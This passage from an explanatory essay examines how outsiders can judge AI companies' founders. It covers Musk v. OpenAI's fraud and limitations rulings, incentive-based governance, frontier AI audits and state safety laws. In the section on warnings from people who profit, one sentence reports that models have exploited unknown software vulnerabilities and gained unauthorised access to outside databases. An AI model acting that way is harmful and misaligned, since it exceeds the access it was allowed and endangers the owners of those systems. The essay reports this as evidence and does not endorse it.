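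In *Arlington Heights*, the Court also recognised that official bodies rarely act for a single reason, so a plaintiff has to show only that the improper purpose was one of the motivating factors. The defendant can then try to prove that it would have made the same decision anyway. For an AI company, the equivalent question is whether it would have relaxed the rule if no product had been waiting, which is more useful than asking whether its real motive was money.

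### Badges of fraud

People in debt sometimes give their property to a friend so that their creditors can't take it. They seldom admit this, so courts look for typical signs, known as badges of fraud. The classic English example is *Twyne's Case* (1601). A farmer named Pierce owed money to Twyne and to another man. When the other man sued, Pierce secretly signed everything over to Twyne. He went on using it as his own, and sheared and marked the sheep. The judges also found it suspicious that anyone had felt the need to write in the deed that the gift was made "honestly, truly, and bona fide".

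California's statute now lists eleven badges of fraud. They include transferring substantially all of one's assets, transferring assets to an insider, keeping control of them afterwards, concealing the transfer, and receiving much less than the assets were worth. One badge proves little, because honest people also sell property to relatives, but several together can support an inference of fraud.

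OpenAI's 2019 transfer has some of these badges. The nonprofit moved nearly everything it had into a company in which insiders held stakes, and Altman apparently didn't tell Musk how large the transfer was. But OpenAI announced the new company publicly and promised the nonprofit any profits above the cap. The nonprofit also kept control, which would be suspicious if a debtor did it but was reassuring from a charity. The badges therefore need some adapting, because they were designed to catch people who hide property from creditors, whereas OpenAI's donors feared that a charity's property would end up serving private investors.

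Declarations of good faith also mean something different coming from AI companies. Pierce's deed was unusual because ordinary deeds didn't declare good faith, but every AI company says it wants to benefit humanity, so a company that didn't say so would be the unusual one.

### What the judge decided in January

Musk filed his federal lawsuit on 5 August 2024. OpenAI later asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to rule for it on his main claims without a trial, and she refused on 15 January 2026. American judges can grant such a request only if the evidence leaves no real factual dispute for a trial to resolve, and they must draw every reasonable inference in favour of the side opposing it.

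In response to the fraud claim, OpenAI argued that Altman and Brockman's assurances in 2017 and 2018 weren't statements of fact. The judge rejected this, relying on *Lazar*, and found that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" that he intended to deceive Musk. She did not find that he had intended to, and because the rules required her to prefer the reading that helped Musk, she didn't need to decide whether OpenAI's more innocent reading of the notes was better.

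OpenAI's second argument was that Musk hadn't relied on the assurances. He had testified that in 2017 he "started to suspect that he was being swindled", and he had then stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million. But he kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020, and said he had agreed to continue once he understood that it would remain an open-source nonprofit. The judge left a jury to decide whether he had believed the assurances and whether that was reasonable.

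OpenAI also pointed out that Musk had given most of his money before anyone made the assurances. The judge replied that this affected how much he could recover, not whether the statements could be fraudulent. By her account, he gave just under $10 million, about a quarter of his total donations, after leaving the board in February 2018. The assurances can't have induced his 2016 gifts, so even if he had won this part of the fraud claim, it would have been little evidence of whether the founders were sincere in 2015.

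The order also shows how a court infers what a company knew. Musk accused Microsoft of knowingly helping OpenAI to betray its donors, a claim that required Microsoft to have had more than a suspicion of wrongdoing. The judge combined several pieces of evidence. Microsoft's Kevin Scott had wondered in 2018 whether the donors knew of Altman's plans. Notes of a meeting in October 2020 recorded Microsoft executives worrying about getting "caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning" (presumably OpenAI). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had talked about thinking through Musk's perspective on "closed openai". Microsoft also knew of the 2022 proposal to remove the nonprofit from formal control.

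No witness had testified to telling Microsoft about any duty to Musk, and OpenAI had assured Microsoft in writing that the two companies' deals broke no obligations. The judge decided that this evidence contradicted Musk's case but didn't defeat it. Her approach makes sense for investigating a company, since each executive may know only part of the story. But it can overstate what the company knew if nobody there put the parts together.

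### How the fraud claims left the case

The jury in Musk's case against OpenAI never considered fraud. On 24 April 2026, three days before jury selection, the judge agreed to Musk's request to "streamline" the case by dropping his fraud claims (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). Of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint, two against OpenAI remained: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A third claim accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

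Neither of the remaining claims against OpenAI required Musk to prove that a founder had lied. He could show a breach of charitable trust by proving that he gave money for a specific purpose and that OpenAI used it for something else, even if everyone had been sincere when he gave it. Unjust enrichment concerns whether someone unfairly kept a benefit.

Musk's request to withdraw the fraud claims is only weak evidence that the founders were honest. A plaintiff with overwhelming proof of a lie would probably want the jury to rule on it, so Musk may have thought his proof fell short of that. But his testimony that he felt swindled in 2017 made reliance hard to prove whether or not Altman and Brockman were lying. He also had a lot to gain from the simpler claims, under which he was seeking as much as $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm.

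### A verdict about dates

The jury heard 11 days of testimony and gave an advisory verdict, which the judge could have ignored. She had split the trial into two phases, the first on whether the defendants were liable and the second on what they should pay or change.

Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans* sets out the judge's instructions in Musk's case against OpenAI. A donation creates a charitable trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. Musk said he had given his money for the safe, open-source development of AI for everyone's benefit, while OpenAI said he had simply supported OpenAI.

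But first the jurors had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, counted from when he knew, or should have known, that he had a claim. He was therefore too late if he knew or should have known of the first claim before 5 August 2021, or of the second before 5 August 2022. For the claim against Microsoft, the date was 14 November 2021.

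This put both sides in an awkward position. OpenAI denied wronging Musk but had to argue that he should have noticed the wrong long ago. Musk had to explain why Microsoft's 2023 investment alarmed him when its 2019 and 2021 investments hadn't. His lawyer, Steven Molo, called the 2023 deal a "horse of a different color". Microsoft's lawyer kept returning to Musk's September 2020 tweet that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

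Legal and ordinary reasoning can treat the same evidence very differently. Musk's tweet is evidence that his complaint is sincere, because he posted it more than two years before he founded a competitor. In court, the tweet helped the other side show that he had waited too long to sue.

On 18 May, after less than two hours, the jurors unanimously found that he had. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once, saying "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The claim against Microsoft failed too, because it depended on the claim for breach of trust.

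Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). His lawyers were still preparing the appeal on 26 May, when *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported that they were also preparing for a possible second trial phase on competition law. A party normally cannot appeal until the trial court has dealt with every claim, so Musk's lawyer Molo expected to ask for permission to appeal sooner, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*.

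The judge suggested that Musk might find it hard to win an appeal, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and when Musk should have known about his claims is largely a question of fact. Even if he won the appeal, the most likely result would be a new hearing on charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He has withdrawn the claims about lying.

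### What nobody decided

The verdict form in the Musk v. OpenAI trial had eight questions, and the jury needed to answer only two, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026). Most of what the public wanted to know was covered by the other six questions or wasn't on the form.

| Question | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Did Altman or Brockman make a promise that they didn't intend to keep? | The judge allowed a trial on it, then Musk withdrew the claim |
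| Did Musk's donations create a charitable trust? | The jury didn't reach it |
| If so, did OpenAI breach the trust? | The jury didn't reach it |
| Did the defendants unjustly enrich themselves? | The jury didn't reach it |
| Did Microsoft knowingly help? | The jury didn't reach it |
| Had Musk behaved too badly himself to win? | The jury didn't reach it |
| Did Musk sue in time? | No |

OpenAI's "unclean hands" defence raised the question of Musk's own behaviour. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that OpenAI accused him of trying to hire away its staff for a rival AI business.

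People on all sides have read more into the verdict than it contains. MLex described it as a finding that the defendants "did not breach" Musk's charitable trust. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said it confirmed that the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk wrote that the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity, though the jury had not found that they stole it.

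The verdict is slight evidence against the idea that OpenAI's founders hid the whole change of direction until 2023. If Musk should have known by August 2021 that he might have a claim, the change must have been reasonably visible to an attentive donor by then. The verdict has almost no bearing on what the founders intended in 2015.

### Where legal standards mislead outsiders

In most American civil cases, the plaintiff has to show that each part of a claim is more likely true than not. A juror who thinks there is a 45% chance that a founder lied must therefore find for the founder. It would be a mistake to treat that verdict as proof of the founder's honesty, including when deciding whether to donate again.

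Verdicts for the plaintiff can mislead as well. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen pointed out in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) that a plaintiff can prove every element of a claim separately while the whole claim remains improbable. Suppose the five elements of fraud are independent and a juror is 80% sure of each. The plaintiff should win, yet the chance that all five are true is only about 33%. In real cases the elements are usually connected, which makes the problem smaller, but a headline such as "Court finds founder lied" may still suggest more certainty than the verdict supports.

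Rulings before trial are even easier to misread. Critics who quote the January order as a finding that Brockman lied to Musk omit that the judge had to give Musk the benefit of the doubt.

Legal deadlines for bringing claims exist because memories fade, documents disappear and people need to get on with their lives. These reasons don't make a late accusation false. An outsider should discount old evidence only as far as it has become less reliable, and Brockman's notes are as informative now as they were in August 2021.

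The parties control much of what a court considers. Musk chose which claims to drop, and each side chose which witnesses to call and which documents to show. The judge narrowed the evidence further, and wouldn't let the AI researcher Stuart Russell use the word "extinction" in front of the jury because she thought it would be prejudicial. That was reasonable, since it kept jurors focused on a dispute about donations. But the founders said they had started OpenAI partly because they feared such a catastrophe, so anyone judging their sincerity needs to know how seriously they took that risk.

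In closing arguments, the lawyers presented the case as a choice between Musk and Altman. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* quotes Musk's lawyer, Molo, telling the jurors that if they didn't believe Altman, the defendants "cannot win". OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked them to compare the two men, saying the documents supported Altman but not Musk. The jurors decided the case on what Musk should have known by certain dates, which didn't require them to decide whether Altman was honest.

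## Judging an organisation without settling its motives

Some people who study AI companies think outsiders should leave the founders' honesty undecided, as the jurors in *Musk v. Altman* did. They think competition, investors and legal control predict a company's behaviour much better than its founders' character does.

### The case for ignoring character

Toner and McCauley (2024), two of the directors who dismissed Altman, came to roughly this view in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*. They argued that private companies can't reliably govern themselves for the public good under the pressure of profit, so governments have to regulate them. Altman had returned within five days of his dismissal. Toner and McCauley have a reason to blame the system, since the other explanation is that the board handled the dismissal badly. But even if it did, a safeguard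 that only a very skilful board can use is a weak one.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have a more general theory of "amoral drift", which predicts that market pressure and weak legal safeguards will gradually lead a company to abandon its social mission. This can happen through a takeover. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 because it turns down profitable but harmful business, and would be worth $110 if it accepted that business. A bidder offers $105. Even shareholders who admire the company's restraint may sell, because no small shareholder can stop the takeover by refusing.

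Anthropic's founders hold enough votes to block a bid like this, but they still need chips and researchers, so suppliers and staff can also put pressure on them. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, published in the Harvard Law Review, attributes Altman's return to OpenAI to pressure from Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier, and from staff whom OpenAI could not replace.

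English kings used to manipulate or break the terms of their loans, which made lenders wary and credit expensive. After 1688 they needed Parliament's consent for major changes. *The Enlightened Absolutists* uses this history to argue that constraints must be self-enforcing, meaning that the people they bind still have reasons to comply after agreeing to them. It adds that the US Constitution did not rely on virtuous leaders. Anthropic's board can rewrite the company's safety policy, so the board is in roughly the same position as the Crown before 1688.

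The history of OpenAI and Anthropic partly supports this argument. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and chose a different legal structure, but both companies took billions of dollars from investors and loosened promises that had become inconvenient. An observer could have predicted much of this from the price of computing power, without knowing anything about the founders.

### Claims that outsiders can check

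If character is a poor guide, companies need another way to earn trust. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) compares AI with air travel. Passengers trust the technology, laws and institutions that make flying safe, rather than an aircraft manufacturer's publicity about safety.

Brundage and his co-authors wanted AI developers to make verifiable claims, which are statements precise enough to be false and open to evidence for or against them. An auditor could use a company's records to test one of their sample claims, "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified". It is much harder to say what would refute another, a promise to "act in a way that aligns with society's interests".

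A method borrowed from safety engineering separates a claim, the evidence for it and the argument connecting the two. OpenAI's promise of computing power to the Superalignment team shows why all three matter. Outsiders knew the claim, but OpenAI did not publish the evidence, such as records of which projects used which chips. It also did not publish a rule for what counted towards the promise, which an argument would have needed.

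In 2020, Brundage and colleagues recommended that at least one AI laboratory measure in great detail the computing power used for a single project. Brundage worked at OpenAI then, so somebody at the company had thought about this problem three years before the promise.

Outside auditors could do some of this checking. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed giving them secure access to a company's private information, including its decision records and how it allocates computing power, and letting them interview staff. They described four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. They recommended the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible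 yet. A good audit report in 2026 therefore still depends partly on the company's honesty.

### What the law requires

Three American states have passed similar laws for the largest AI developers. The table draws on comparisons in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
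|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes, with an anonymous reporting channel |

All three laws let companies design most of their own safeguards. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that California relies on companies' expertise to manage the risks and lets government bodies check what the companies say. Illinois will add auditors, but NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that they will test each company against its own standards. A company that promises very little should pass easily.

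Illinois's fines are small: up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic's revenue averaged more than $3 million an hour in the first half of 2026. Publicity may be a stronger deterrent, because auditors must explain every departure from the law and companies must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

California enacted two more AI audit laws in September. One sets criteria for approving independent verification organisations, and the other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). OpenAI supported both, but its support is weak evidence of its character because neither law requires an AI laboratory to undergo an audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

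Stronger rules may follow. Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked California officials to consider placing auditors inside the laboratories and requiring a "kill switch" for the most capable models. He released wide-ranging recommendations on 18 November, and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reported that he supported the switch. These are still proposals, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has opposed state regulation of this kind.

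If developers choose and pay their auditors, a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. People also move between companies and the groups that scrutinise them. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves don't show that either person was biased, but Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before auditors move to or from the industry.

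### Two companies with the same rules

Better rules reduce the need to know a founder's motives, but they don't remove it. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, work under the same law, publish the same safety framework and face the same annual audit. Alder's chief executive counts harm to strangers as heavily as losses to her company, while Birch's counts only his company's losses. Each company has a new model with a 10% chance of doing $1 billion of damage to other people, which is an expected harm of $100 million. Delaying the release would let either company fix the problem.

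Each chief executive delays the model if the delay costs less than the losses he or she expects from releasing it. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Cost of delay | Expected penalty for releasing | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors check a clear rule against releasing it | 50 | 80 | Delays | Delays |
| The rules don't mention this danger | 50 | 5 | Delays | Releases |
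| The rules don't mention it, and a rival is about to launch | 500 | 5 | Releases | Releases |

Where a clear rule applies, nobody needs to know anything about the two chief executives. Where no clear rule applies, Alder's chief executive weighs $105 million against the $50 million cost of delay and waits, while Birch's weighs only $5 million and doesn't wait. When a rival is about to launch, even the concern Alder's chief executive has for strangers isn't enough to justify waiting. A rule that made the rival wait too would lower the cost of delay, so regulation can help sincere founders as well as restrain insincere ones.

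The second situation is probably common, because legislators can't list every danger of models that don't exist yet. The two leaders would also behave differently when a safety test gave an unclear result, or when an auditor failed to ask the right question. They might use an unreleased model differently inside their own companies. They would want different laws too, and Alder's chief executive might ask the state to cover the new danger while Birch's lobbied against it. The two companies would then be under the same rules only because neither leader had got the law they wanted.

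Incentives also explain some decisions poorly. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, although most of the commercial pressure on it favoured accepting them. Even Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 depended partly on his character, because a chief executive who accepted his dismissal under the same rules would have left the board in charge.

Brundage and colleagues did not think checking claims could entirely replace judging character. They acknowledged that outsiders can't verify every important claim, and an appendix to their report lists benevolence, integrity and ability as three pillars of trustworthiness.

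Motive matters for blame as well. If two companies cause the same accident, one because a careful test missed a fault and the other because a manager hid the test result, the second deserves much more blame, even though the victims suffer equally. An Illinois law draws a similar distinction. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but makes an exception for good faith, so a judge may still have to work out what a manager believed.

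### Warnings from people who profit

A locksmith who says your lock is easy to pick may want to sell you a new one, but that doesn't make the lock any harder to pick. The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of its source instead of looking at the evidence for it. Critics who see AI companies' warnings as marketing commit this fallacy if they conclude that the danger must be imaginary.

The companies' motives don't change what AI systems have already done. Ziosi and colleagues report that models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Someone who thinks Amodei warns about AI only to sell it still has to explain these incidents. Admirers can make the opposite mistake by treating a founder's sincere fear of AI as proof that AI is dangerous.

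Motive matters when a speaker offers nothing except their word. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that an unreleased model is dangerous. A disinterested expert who has tested it would have a 90% chance of calling it dangerous if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't. Her warning has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the listener's estimate to 79%. A company that gains from alarming people might have a 90% chance of giving the same warning whether or not the model is dangerous. Its warning would then have a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave the estimate at 30%.

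In that case, the listener should ignore the company's warning, not treat it as evidence that the model is safe. Likewise, a company's reassurance is not evidence either way if the company would have called its model safe whatever its tests had found.

The motive behind a claim matters much less once other people can repeat the tests, though a company may still have chosen which tests to publish. Outsiders usually can't test an unreleased model, and current audits can't rule out deception, so a company's honesty matters most when it makes claims about such models.

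### What a donor, a job applicant and a regulator need to know

Donors need to know the most about motive, because they usually have little power over an organisation once they have given it money. The founders can be vain or ambitious, but donors need to know what they would do if the original plan failed or turned out to be worth billions. Donors can also set terms so that they rely less on trust. Someone who gives $10 million in five yearly payments risks only $2 million at a time, and stating the gift's purpose in writing would avoid an argument like the one Musk and OpenAI had about what his donations were for.

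A job applicant can live with more doubt about the founders' ultimate aims, because she can resign if she later loses confidence in them. She has more need to know whether managers tell their staff the truth, since she will act on what they tell her. Former employees are the best people to ask, particularly those who no longer own shares. Before she joins, she should read the company's severance terms and find out whether the law would protect her if she reported a danger. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for protection in California. She could also write down in advance what would make her leave, because owning shares will give her a reason to think well of the company.

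Regulators need to know the least about motives. The same law covers every large developer, and founders can change their minds or hand over to someone else, so regulators should write rules that would work even if the least scrupulous plausible leader were in charge. They do need to judge how far to believe a company's own reports. A regulator can reasonably inspect a company more often if it has misled officials before, even without knowing why its managers did so.
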